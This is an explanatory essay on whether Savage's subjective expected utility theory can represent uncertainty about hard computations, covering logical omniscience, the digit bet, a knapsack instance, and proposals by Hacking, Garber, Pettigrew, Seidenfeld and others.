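# Can Savage's subjective expected utility represent uncertainty that comes from hard computation?

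## Savage's framework and uncertainty without chance

Subjective expected utility theory is a mathematical account of rational choice under uncertainty. The American statistician Leonard J. Savage published it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and it soon became the dominant framework in decision theory. A person who fits the theory has a probability for each way the unknowns might turn out and a number for how good each possible result would be. They choose the option for which the average of these numbers, weighted by probability, is highest. The theory is called "subjective" because the probabilities are the person's own, so two people can put different odds on the same election and both be rational.

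In most textbook examples the unknowns are matters of fact, such as tomorrow's weather or the winner of a race. But people are also unsure about things that follow from what they already know, because working them out takes too much time or memory. Someone can know what a square root is without knowing the ten-thousandth digit of √2, or have a complete table of distances between forty towns without knowing the shortest tour of them. This computational uncertainty involves no chance and no missing facts, and Savage doubted that his theory could extend to it. Whether it can depends on details of the theory and on what it means for a computation to be hard.

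### States, acts and consequences

Savage's framework has four ingredients. A state is a full description of how the unknowns turn out; exactly one state is true, and the chooser does not know which. A consequence is what the chooser ends up with. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The chooser's preference is a ranking of acts.

Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain the set-up with a race between three horses, A, B and C. There are three states, one for each possible winner. A bet that pays $100 if A wins and nothing otherwise is an act, and so is a bet that pays $25 if B or C wins. A gift of $50 whoever wins is a constant act. Any set of states, such as "B or C wins", is an event.

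Savage wanted a ranking of all acts, meaning all functions from states to consequences, and not only of the bets a bookmaker offers. In a race with three possible winners and four possible payouts, there are 4³ = 64 acts, and this number grows exponentially with the number of states.

Savage started from preference because it is the one ingredient that an outsider can observe, and he derived both probability and utility from seven axioms about it. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had independently derived probabilities from the rates at which a person will bet, assuming that money measures value. They proved that betting rates obey the axioms of probability exactly when they are coherent, meaning that no set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead took probabilities as known and derived utility, a scale of value, from preferences.

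### The axioms

The first axiom, P1, is that the ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two acts, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent, so P1 rules out having no idea how to compare them. Transitive means that someone who prefers $100 on A to $100 on B, and $100 on B to $25 on B or C, also prefers $100 on A to $25 on B or C.

Under P2, the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same consequence in some states, that consequence should not affect the choice between them. Pawitan and Lee illustrate this with four bets.

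| Bet | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If C wins, f and g pay the same, and so do f′ and g′. If A or B wins, f′ pays the same as f, and g′ the same as g. So under P2, a person who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′. Savage illustrated P2 with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican candidate won the next election, would also buy it if the Democrat won, and concludes that he should buy it. As Pawitan and Lee point out, this example involves only two acts, while P2 involves four, and it better fits the simpler principle that an option at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.

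Under P3, tastes do not depend on the state. A person who prefers a gift of $100 to one of $50 would also prefer receiving $100 to $50 if A wins. Most people's ranking of an umbrella and a pair of sunglasses changes with the weather, which seems to violate P3. The usual answer is to describe the consequences more fully, for example as "staying dry on a wet day" instead of "an umbrella". P3 makes an exception for null events. An event is null when the person is indifferent between any two acts that differ only inside it, which Savage took as a sign that the person has ruled the event out.

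P4 requires that a person's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prize. Suppose someone would rather have a ticket that pays $100 if A wins than one that pays $100 if B wins. Then they would also rather have a bicycle if A wins than the same bicycle if B wins, provided they want a bicycle at all. Since the prize doesn't affect the choice, the only explanation left is that they think A is more likely to win than B. P4 is therefore the step that lets an observer infer beliefs from choices.

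The other three axioms are more technical: P5 excludes a person who is indifferent between everything, P6 allows the states to be divided finely enough to give every event an exact probability, and P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. P6 does have one substantive effect: it requires infinitely many states, so three horses alone are not enough. The standard remedy is to include in each state the results of an infinite sequence of coin tosses.

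### The representation theorem and Bayes' law

Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey all seven axioms, then there are a probability measure μ on the states and a utility function U on the consequences such that, for any two acts f and g,

the person prefers g to f exactly when Σ μ(s)·U(f(s)) < Σ μ(s)·U(g(s)),

where each sum runs over all the states s. (With infinitely many states an integral takes the place of the sum.) Each side of the inequality is a subjective expected utility: the average of the utilities of an act's consequences, weighted by the chooser's own probabilities for the states. There is only one μ that works. U is fixed except for its zero and its unit, much as a temperature scale is.

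A bettor gives horses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and for such small sums the bettor's utility equals the dollar amount. The $100 bet on A is then worth 50, the $100 bet on B is worth 30, and the $25 bet on B or C is worth 12.5. This calculation derives choices from probabilities, but the theorem starts with the choices and shows that the probabilities and utilities exist. The bettor need not have calculated anything, so the bettor is usually said to choose *as if* maximizing expected utility.

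Learning enters through conditional preference. Because of P2, a person's ranking of two acts given some event E does not depend on what the acts would pay outside E. So when the person learns that E is true, they can drop the states outside E and scale up the probabilities of the remaining ones until they add up to one. Written for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, this is Bayes' law:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E).

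The left side is the probability of H after learning E. On the right, P(H) is the probability of H before learning E, and P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true.

*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) describes a task well suited to Bayes' law, in which the evidence is random and accumulates quickly. A security will pay $1 or nothing, with equal chances. In each of thirty periods the investor sees a signal, which is positive with probability 0.7 if the security is going to pay and with probability 0.3 if it is not. After one positive signal, the probability that it will pay is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7. A second positive signal raises it to about 0.84. An investor who has seen 21 positive and 9 negative signals, the typical record of a security that pays, should put the odds that it will pay at about 26,000 to 1.

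### Description and norm

Savage distinguished two uses of the axioms from the start. The empirical use is to predict how people choose, and the axioms are judged by how well those predictions match what people do. For the normative use, Savage compared the axioms with logic, where someone who accepts certain propositions ought to accept what follows from them, and someone who notices an inconsistency has a reason to change something. The French economist Maurice Allais had devised two pairs of gambles in which many people's choices break P2. When Savage found that his own first answers broke it too, he kept the axiom and corrected his answers.

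Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that experiments can count against Savage's theory as a norm. Research since 1954 had shown that people often violate the axioms, and on Shafer's analysis, Savage's case for the norm relies heavily on assumptions that this research had refuted. If so, the normative and descriptive uses of the theory are less separate than its defenders believed.

Hard computation could undermine both uses of the theory. The theory is an implausible description if nobody could construct the ranking that P1 involves, and doubtful advice if following it takes more effort than the better choice is worth. Bossaerts and colleagues object to the ranking of acts as a description and to learning by Bayes' law as a norm.

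### What makes a computation hard

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of elementary steps needed to solve it grows with the length n of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it never takes more than k·nᶜ steps, for some fixed numbers k and c. For an input of length 60, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 3,600, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than a billion billion, or about 36 years at a billion steps a second.

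P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a solution that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group requires looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300.

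A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the largest group of mutual friends and finding the shortest tour through a list of towns are both NP-hard. No known algorithm always solves such a problem in polynomial time.

No one has proved that there isn't one, either. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026, and Fortnow ranked it as the biggest one in mathematics once the Riemann hypothesis had been proved. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence that they differ from 97 to 95 percent when AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted a related conjecture, then raised it to 96 percent when the two companies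 proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson, a leading theorist, thus revises the probability of a mathematical statement, which is true or false whatever anyone finds out, much as the investor revises the odds on a security.

The refuted conjecture is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, called clauses, each of which involves at most three variables. The running time of the algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) grows more slowly than 2 to the power of any fixed fraction of n, though still not polynomially. So "NP-hard" does not mean "takes exponential time", although people often use the two as synonyms. In practice nothing has changed so far.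 Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that the parallel algorithm from OpenAI amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that reaches that size.

These classes also leave open how hard any particular decision is, because they describe how the worst case grows as inputs get longer. Two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of work. Bossaerts and colleagues give the example of sorting, where many methods need much less work for a list that is already in order than for a scrambled one. A single input, or instance, cannot be NP-hard, because for any one instance there is a trivial program that prints the right answer, though writing it requires knowing the answer. Fortnow makes a similar point about the open question of whether P equals NP. The two might be equal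 by way of an algorithm too slow to use, or they might differ while existing software works well on the cases people care about. Calling a problem NP-hard is therefore a claim about all methods that must work on every instance, and showing that a particular instance is hard for a particular person takes a separate argument.

### The digit bet and the knapsack

The first of two examples comes from *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999). A person can choose either $100 or a box. The box holds $0 if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a specified digit, and $200 otherwise. In Savage's terms, the $100 is a constant act, and the box is an act that gives $0 in some states and $200 in the others. Ten states seem to be enough, one for each possible value of the digit. Someone who thought the ten values equally likely would value the box at 0.9 × $200 = $180 and take it.

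The digit bet is not hard in the sense of the last few paragraphs, because the pencil-and-paper method for square roots yields one digit after another, with work that grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A computer reaches the 10,000th digit almost at once. A person with a pencil would need tens of millions of single-digit operations, so they can't work out the digit if they have to choose within a minute. Yet the definition of a square root determines the digit. Someone who knew all the logical and mathematical consequences of what they know (philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience) would know what is in the box.

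The second example is an instance of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with given values and weights to maximize total value without exceeding a weight limit. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general. Bossaerts and colleagues use ten items and a weight limit of 265.

| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 21 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 141 | 97 | 1.45 |
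| 3 | 46 | 32 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 30 | 21 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 74 | 52 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 105 | 75 | 1.40 |
| 7 | 119 | 86 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 160 | 116 | 1.38 |
| 9 | 59 | 43 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 71 | 54 | 1.31 |

An obvious method is to take the items in order of value per unit of weight until the next one does not fit. That gives items 1 to 5, with a value of 322 and a weight of 223. The remaining 42 units of capacity are unused, because the lightest item left weighs 43. The best set is items 2, 5 and 8, with a value of 375 and a weight of exactly 265.

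A set can be worth almost as much as the best set while sharing few of its items. Items 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 also weigh exactly 265 and are worth 372, three less than the maximum, but only one of them is in the best set. A person who takes this combination to be the best is wrong about most of what belongs in the knapsack.

The instance is easy for a computer. Ten items have only 1,024 subsets, and a standard method needs only a table of about 2,700 entries, one for each combination of an item and a whole-number weight limit up to 265. The knapsack problem is still NP-hard, since the table grows with the limit itself and becomes enormous when the limit has many digits. Ten items are enough to leave a person with a few minutes in real doubt about the answer.

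Anyone can add up the value and weight of a given set, but the person does not know whether some other set is better. Bossaerts and colleagues turn this uncertainty into a bet by attaching a security to each of the ten items. Each security pays $1 if its item is in the best set and nothing otherwise, and the person has to choose some of the securities. A state is then a list of which securities pay. There seem to be 1,024 states, the same number as for ten securities whose payoffs depended on chance.

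Savage's theory treats a coin that nobody has tossed yet the same way as a fixed quantity that somebody does not know. Pawitan and Lee note that it applies unchanged to a race that is already over, as long as the bettor has not heard the result. But the bettor can describe, without contradiction, a world in which another horse won. Nobody can do that for a world in which √2 has a different 10,000th digit, or in which the same weights and values give a best set other than items 2, 5 and 8. Only one of the ten states in the digit bet is possible, and only one of the 1,024 in the knapsack. What, then, is a person's probability about when they give the named digit a one in ten chance, or think it an even chance that item 8 belongs in the best set?

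## Why a mathematical fact gets probability zero or one

Savage knew he had no good answer to this question. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) he imagined someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether anyone could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether doing so would lead to paradox, as he was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". He also thought the theory might need no amendment, only clearer guidance on how to use it.

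### A quantity that is the same in every state

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) point out in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* that the obligation to compute comes from the way mathematicians set up probability. That setup starts with a measure space, which consists of a set of states, a collection of events and a probability for every event. The set of all states has probability 1 and the empty set has probability 0. An uncertain quantity is a function that assigns a number to each state. Tomorrow's temperature, for example, is 15 degrees in some states and 20 in others.

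The sixth decimal digit of π is 2 in every state, whoever wins the race and whatever the weather. So the event "the sixth decimal is 2" contains every state and has probability 1, while the event "the sixth decimal is 7" contains none and has probability 0, however the bettor distributes probability over the states.

If A entails B, every state in A is also in B, so B is at least as probable as A. Two logically equivalent statements are true in the same states and so have the same probability, even if the shortest proof that they are equivalent is a thousand pages long. This logical omniscience comes from Savage's definitions of events as sets of states and acts as functions on states, and is not stated in any of his seven axioms. The box in the digit bet pays the same amount in every state, so it is the same act as either a gift of $200 or a gift of nothing, and it cannot be worth $180 in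 Savage's ranking.

De Finetti's betting test leads to the same conclusion. A person names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if some statement is true, and a gambler then chooses whether to buy the ticket from them or sell it to them at that price. If the person names ten cents for "the sixth decimal of π is 7", the gambler sells. The ticket pays nothing in any state, so the person is certain to lose ten cents and is incoherent by de Finetti's definition. However, the gambler has to know the digit to exploit this person, whereas exploiting a bookmaker whose prices for three horses add up to $1.10 requires only addition.

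On the standard account, not knowing the smallest prime above one million is a defect of reason, while not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds is ordinary uncertainty. The philosopher Daniel Garber called this contrast absurd in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), arguing that the first kind of ignorance should be no more irrational than the second.

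Ignorance of mathematics also affects bets that do involve chance. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a point that falls at random in a circle of radius r, with equal chances for regions of equal area. The chance that it lands in the inscribed square is the ratio of the two areas, 2r²/πr², or 2/π. A statistician who knows everything about this random mechanism, but knows π only as far as 3.14159, doesn't know her own probability exactly. She can work out that it begins 0.6366, but not whether the next digit is 1 or 2. If someone offers her a ticket for 63.662 cents that pays $1 if the point lands in the square, she can't tell that the price is very slightly too high.

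### An assistant who withholds information

One response is to keep the theory and control what the person knows. The British statistician I. J. Good invented the Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who sees all the data and passes on only what the statistician asked for. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the Stooge to let the statistician learn the sixth decimal of π.

The Stooge takes a circle of radius √2 centred on the origin, so that the corners of the inscribed square lie at (±1, ±1). He draws points at random in the circle. A point is in the square if both its coordinates lie between −1 and 1, which is easy to check without knowing π. After each draw he tells the statistician "yes" or "no". He tells her only that the region he is checking belongs to a large family constructible with ruler and compass. To her the reports are like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias θ, and she can coherently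 start with a uniform distribution for θ between 0 and 1.

In the example, the Stooge draws 10¹⁶ points, and the fraction of yeses is 0.63661977236. By Bayes' law, the statistician's probability that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is above 0.999. The Stooge knows that θ is 2/π, and every θ in that range gives a π that begins 3.141592. He therefore reports that she assigns a probability of at least 0.999 to the sixth decimal of π being 2.

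The trick depends on hiding from the statistician that the region is the inscribed square. If she knew this, she would know that θ is the constant 2/π, and she could no longer coherently spread her probability over a range of values. The usual principle is that a person should use all the evidence they have. The statistician avoids violating this principle herself by leaving it to the Stooge to do so.

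Seidenfeld and colleagues object that the statistician has no recipe for turning what she does know about π into a suitable substitute quantity. In their example, she already knew π to five decimals, which fixes the first four digits of 2/π. A uniform distribution for θ ignores that knowledge, and she can't use that knowledge without finding out what θ is. The sampling would also take nearly four months at a billion points a second, while a schoolchild with a good series for π could get the digit in an afternoon. Estimating a constant from random samples is a standard numerical technique, the Monte Carlo method, but it is not a convincing description of what people do when they are unsure about a calculation.

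### Worlds the person has not ruled out

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a less demanding standard of rationality. In his version of the betting test, a bet on a mathematical statement pays only when someone has found out the answer, and a sure loss counts as irrational only if the person was in a position to foresee it. Hacking also noticed that a person can know one thing, know that it implies another, and still not know the other, because they have never put the two together. Working out a digit therefore teaches the person something new, and they revise their probabilities as they would on hearing the result of a race.

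The axioms of probability survive in a weaker form. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, sets them out roughly as follows.

| Standard axiom | Hacking's version |
|---|---|
| Every logical truth has probability 1. | A statement has probability 1 once the person has learned that it is a logical truth. |
| Every contradiction has probability 0. | A statement has probability 0 once the person has learned that it is a contradiction. |
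| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | The equation holds once the person has learned which statement amounts to "A or B" and which to "A and B". |

Pettigrew's case for the change depends on which possible worlds count when judging whether a choice is irrational. Accepting a set of bets that is sure to lose is irrational because refusing them would be better in every possible world. Counting only the actual world would make every unlucky choice irrational, and counting all and only the logically possible worlds would make a person irrational for missing things they had no way to see. Pettigrew, following Hacking, counts the worlds that are "personally possible", which are those the person has not ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. Some of these worlds may contradict logic or mathematics.

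Suppose a person gives sentence A a probability of 0.6, B 0.5 and C 0.3, without noticing that C is a long-winded way of writing "A or B". As far as they can tell, the three sentences could be true or false in any of eight combinations, and no set of bets at prices matching these probabilities loses in all eight. Once they read C properly, four of the combinations drop out. A gambler can now sell them a $1 ticket on A for 60 cents and buy one on C from them for 30. Whenever A pays, C pays too, so the gambler ends up at least 30 cents ahead. To be coherent, the person must now give C at least as much probability as A and as B, and no more than the sum of the two. If they later find that A and B can't both be true, they must give C exactly the sum.

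A further rule tells the person how to revise their probabilities. Suppose they know what C means and give A, B and C probabilities of 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. The only weights on the remaining combinations that fit these figures are 2/12 for both A and B, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If they then learn from a truth table that A and B are never true together, they strike out the first combination and scale up the rest, which gives A, B and C new probabilities of 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. Pettigrew proves that a person who plans to revise in any other way is open to a set of bets, some before the discovery and some after, that loses in every world they regard as possible.

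Seidenfeld and colleagues suspect that this permits too much, because letting each person determine their own list of possible worlds may leave little difference between coherent and incoherent. Sinan Dogramaci raised a similar worry, that the rule "be certain of whatever holds in all your worlds" might be empty, since any statement could be false in some world that someone has failed to rule out. Pettigrew replies that the rule still requires every experienced reasoner to be certain of some statements, though no statement is required of everyone. For example, he has taught logic for years and has derived "if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p" in several proof systems, so he would violate the rule if a lapse left him only half sure of it.

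The original problem might also return one level up, because a statement could be true in all the worlds a person has left without the person realizing it. Pettigrew replies that this can't happen, because ruling out the last world in which the statement is false just is realizing that it is true. But a Sudoku solver might cross out eight digits in a square, each for a separate reason, and not notice that only 5 remains. To defend his reply, Pettigrew would need to add a contradictory world in which the square holds no digit. This defense is consistent, but it makes the list of worlds little more than a record of the inferences the solver has made.

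Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper object that Hacking makes logical ignorance permissible but doesn't explain which inferences people with ordinary mental resources can and can't make. They think his account would excuse someone who never bothered to draw even the simplest conclusion. Pettigrew answers the charge of laziness by comparing the expected benefit of a piece of reasoning with the effort it takes. A logic teacher could verify one of de Morgan's laws with almost no effort, so a teacher who is unsure of it is open to criticism, while a first-year student might not be. A being that could reason without any effort would have to be logically omniscient. Pettigrew leaves open how people get from premises to conclusions, and he regards Bjerring and Skipper's work on that question as a complement to his own.

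Hacking's approach lets the person value the box in the digit bet at $180 again, because they have not ruled out any of the ten digits. But it relies on impossible worlds, which contradict mathematics, and whether Savage's theorem still works with them is a separate question.

### Entailment as an atom

Garber came to the problem of logical omniscience through the history of science. In 1915 Albert Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity on the ground that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' law seems to make this argument worthless. If the evidence e is already certain, then P(e) = 1 and P(e | h) = 1, so P(h | e) equals P(h) and e cannot support a new hypothesis h.

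Garber answered that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that the theory entailed the anomaly, not because of the anomaly itself. A logically omniscient scientist could never make such a discovery, because they would see all the consequences of a hypothesis as soon as they thought of it. So a realistic account of learning from experience must also explain how people learn logical facts.

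Garber's solution is to shrink the language. Bayesian theory usually aims to give a probability to every sentence of science, but Garber takes one problem at a time and lists only the few sentences that matter to it. He treats each sentence as an atom, a unit whose internal structure plays no part in the calculation. "h entails e" is one of these atoms. The possible states are all the ways of assigning true or false to the atoms, and in some of them "h entails e" is false even if h does in fact entail e. A person can therefore give it a probability of 0.4 without facing a loss in every one of these states.

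To make the new atom behave like an entailment, Garber adds one condition:

P(h and e and "h entails e") = P(h and "h entails e").

This condition is modus ponens in terms of probability. It assigns probability 0 to any state in which h is true and h entails e, but e is false. Garber proves that a person can meet this condition and still be unsure about every entailment except those from a tautology to a contradiction, which must get probability 0. He also gives a numerical example in which e is old evidence and therefore certain.

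| | h is true | h is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h entails e | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h does not entail e | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The probability of h is 0.4 before the discovery. Afterwards only the first row remains, and the probability rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, because the newly learned logical fact makes the old evidence support h.

The table shows that this can happen, but not that it should. With 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 below, all the totals stay the same and Garber's condition still holds, but the discovery lowers the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.25. Whether the model fits Einstein depends on what his probabilities were, and Garber accepts that only the historical record could settle that. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), goes further and argues that no solution of this type can work, and that the classical theory can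 deal with old evidence without changes. If he is right, Einstein's case gives no reason to drop omniscience, though the digit bet still does.

A more basic difficulty is that Garber's person must still be certain of every tautology in the small language, meaning every sentence that is true however one assigns true and false to its atoms. A sentence is a tautology exactly when no assignment makes its negation true, so a fast general method for recognizing tautologies would also solve 3-SAT quickly. What the person must be certain of also depends on how the theorist writes a claim down. In the ten-item knapsack, take one atom for each item, "this item is in the bag". The claim that no bag within the weight limit is worth more than 375 can be written as a long sentence about these ten atoms that is true under all 1,024 assignments, and the person must then be certain of it. If the theorist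 instead enters the same claim as a single atom, the person may give it any probability.

Pettigrew adds that learning can't always mean finding out that some sentence on the list is true. A beginner who has a probability for "h entails e" may not yet understand how that sentence relates to h and to e. When they come to understand this, they rule out a state directly, and no sentence they had an opinion about expresses what they have learned.

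### Limited logics and divided minds

In 2004, Haim Gaifman also let logically equivalent sentences have different probabilities, but he put the limit on the reasoning. At any time, his reasoner works with a restricted stock of sentences and restricted rules of deduction, and its probabilities have to be coherent only with respect to what it can deduce within those restrictions. If proving two sentences equivalent takes a longer argument than the restrictions allow, the sentences can have different probabilities until the reasoner extends the stock.

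Seidenfeld and colleagues think that Garber's and Gaifman's rules are still too strict, because people's actual ignorance of mathematics doesn't match the limits of any formal system. A strong chess player may see a forced win eight moves deep and then add up a restaurant bill wrongly. They also object that none of Garber, Gaifman and Hacking explains how a person should make decisions with these modified probabilities. This omission is serious for anyone who starts from Savage, because the purpose of his probabilities was to account for choice.

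Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have since offered a decision theory for such people. They represent one mind by a family of probability functions, each of which guides the person only in some circumstances. For example, most people who can spell "dreamt" are at a loss when asked for an English word that ends in "mt". They have the information for spelling but not for answering the riddle. Each function respects the logic that is obvious given what the person is attending to, and further facts become obvious as their attention moves. The person can then use expected utility to decide what to attend to next. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* (Fleisher 2021) applies the same idea of a divided mind to Glymour's problem.

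In 2026 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argued that an adequate theory of why people fail to put together information they already have must model how they store and retrieve it. For example, when someone explains to a chess player why a move loses, the player may already have known each step of the explanation, such as the fact that the bishop can reach a certain square. Schwarz thinks many authors model only the surface pattern of what people do and don't know.

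This fits the chess player and the riddle well, but the digit bet less well. Someone who learned the definition of √2 at school doesn't have its 10,000th digit stored in memory. "Putting it together" would mean doing the whole calculation, and the person lacks the time for that rather than access to the information.

### How incoherent is too incoherent?

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to keep the states and the logic unchanged, admit that the person is incoherent, and measure how incoherent they are. De Finetti's test can only be passed or failed. Someone who rounds their probabilities to ten decimal places and someone who rounds to two may both fail it, but it would be odd to call them equally irrational.

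They first relax the test by letting the person name two prices, one for buying a ticket and a higher one for selling it, so that the person can decline bets when unsure. This alone doesn't help much with mathematics. A ticket on "the sixth decimal of π is 2" is worth exactly $1, so anyone willing to sell it for less is certain to lose money. A ticket on a wrong digit is worth nothing, so anyone willing to pay for it also loses. A person who doesn't know the digit is safe only if they buy at zero and sell at $1, which amounts to not betting.

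The main proposal is the rate of incoherence. The size of a sure loss is no measure of incoherence by itself, because a gambler can double it by doubling every stake. So Seidenfeld and colleagues divide it by an escrow, a sum that reflects how much is at risk in the bets:

rate of incoherence = guaranteed loss / escrow.

The rate is calculated for the worst set of bets the gambler can put together. In the simplest version, the escrow is the sum of the most the person could lose on each bet.

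A race between horses A, B and C gives three states. Suppose a person prices the $1 tickets at 50, 40 and 20 cents. A gambler sells the person all three for $1.10 and pays back $1 whichever horse wins, so the person is guaranteed to lose 10 cents. Each ticket could turn out worthless, so the escrow is $1.10, and the rate is 0.10/1.10, or about 9 percent.

Now someone asks this person to price a new ticket that pays nothing if A wins, 50 cents if B wins and $1 if C wins. A coherent person would calculate an expected value, and the incoherent person can do the same calculation with their faulty probabilities: 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40. Seidenfeld and colleagues call the result a pseudo-expectation. If the person prices the ticket at 40 cents, the gambler gains no further advantage. Selling the person the new ticket, a ticket on A and half a ticket on B brings in $1.10 and pays out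 $1 whoever wins, as before. If the person priced the new ticket at 50 cents, the same package would bring in $1.20, and the rate would rise to nearly 17 percent.

According to their theorem, any price between 30 and 40 cents leaves this person's rate no higher than it was. The pseudo-expectation is at the upper end of this range when the original prices add up to more than $1 and the new ticket's lowest payoff is zero, as here. When the prices add up to less than $1, the range can begin slightly above the pseudo-expectation. When they add up to exactly $1, the range is a single point, the ordinary expected value. A version of Bayes' law also holds. For a bet on C against A that is called off if B wins, the person can use 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), about 0.29, as a coherent person would, without raising the rate. So a person who finds that their probabilities don't add up has no reason to stop calculating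 and guess.

For mathematical facts, Seidenfeld and colleagues change the escrow from the most a person could lose to the size of the stake. Under the first escrow, someone who pays 50 cents for a worthless ticket on "the sixth decimal of π is 7" has a rate of 100 percent, because they are sure to lose the full 50 cents. Someone who pays a thousandth of a cent has the same rate. With the stake as the escrow, the rate for a single price is |c − p|, the distance between the true value c of the constant and the price p that the person puts on it.

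The statistician can now do without the Stooge, so no one has to hide any evidence. She knows that the region is the inscribed square and that θ is 2/π, but she starts with the uniform distribution anyway, knowing it is incoherent. Her first price for the constant is 0.5, which is about 0.137 too low. As she samples, she applies Bayes' law as if her starting distribution were coherent. After a thousand points her estimate will typically be off by about 0.015, and after a million by about 0.0005. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this procedure converges on the true value and the rate of incoherence falls to zero.

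For a mathematical constant, however, |c − p| is the size of the person's error, so a lucky guess can score better than a careful judgment. A careful person who gives each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten has a rate of 0.9 on the ticket for the true digit. Someone who picks a digit on a whim, is 95 percent sure of it and happens to be right has a rate of 0.05. Neither person can work out their own rate without computing the digit, which was the task they wanted to avoid. The convergence theorem applies to evidence that arrives in independent random draws whose chances the person can state coherently. Random points in a circle meet this condition, but the successive lines of a long division and the successive sets someone tries when packing a knapsack do not.

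## States of the world that could not exist

The most direct way to keep the form of Savage's theory is to add states in which the mathematics comes out differently. The digit bet would then keep its ten states, and the rest of the theory would work as before. Nine of the ten would be impossible worlds. Hacking used similar worlds to judge whether betting rates are rational, but Savage's theorem requires more, because one must rank all the acts that can be defined on them.

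### A world with a different digit

In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed that a person knows something if it is true in every possible world that fits what they know. Theorems are true in every possible world, so everyone would seem to know every theorem. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, first published in 1975, Hintikka (1989) defended the analysis against this objection by including worlds that break the laws of logic. Without such worlds, anyone who describes knowledge in terms of worlds must accept that people know all the consequences of what they know.

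Suppose a person knows the definition of √2 but can't tell whether its 10,000th digit is 7. On Hintikka's analysis, they consider possible a world where √2 has its usual definition and that digit is 7. If the digit is 3, that world is contradictory. But the world can be a scenario rather than a complete universe. According to *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, Hintikka thought calling mere scenarios "possible worlds" was "a symptom of intellectual megalomania". For the digit bet, a scenario only has to specify the digit and the contents of the box.

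Logicians have other ways to model people who miss logical consequences, such as listing the sentences each person is aware of. Cozic (2005), in *Impossible states at work*, argues that only impossible worlds carry over well to decisions. A decision rule takes as input the states that the person thinks possible, so a separate list of sentences either has no effect on the choice or requires a new rule.

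In Cozic's example, a person who spends an amount x on insurance will end up with w − rx if there is no disaster and y + x if there is one. They know both formulas but can't work out the values. Cozic therefore pairs each state of nature, "disaster" or "no disaster", with a table of what the person would end up with after each purchase. Some of these tables contain arithmetic errors. The person can then apply a familiar rule, such as choosing the act with the best worst case. Cozic left open how well Savage's axioms would work with such states.

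### Why not simply add the states?

Lipman gives three reasons against enlarging the set of states while keeping the rest of Savage's framework. One is that this creates too many acts. With only the one true state, an act is an amount of money. Lipman counts at least 100,000 states if the person can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits and thinks any digit could have any value, so an act becomes a list of at least 100,000 amounts. With a state for every combination of digits, the number of states would be 1 followed by 10,000 zeros. It seems odd to model limited reasoners as comparing far more options than Savage's ideal chooser does.

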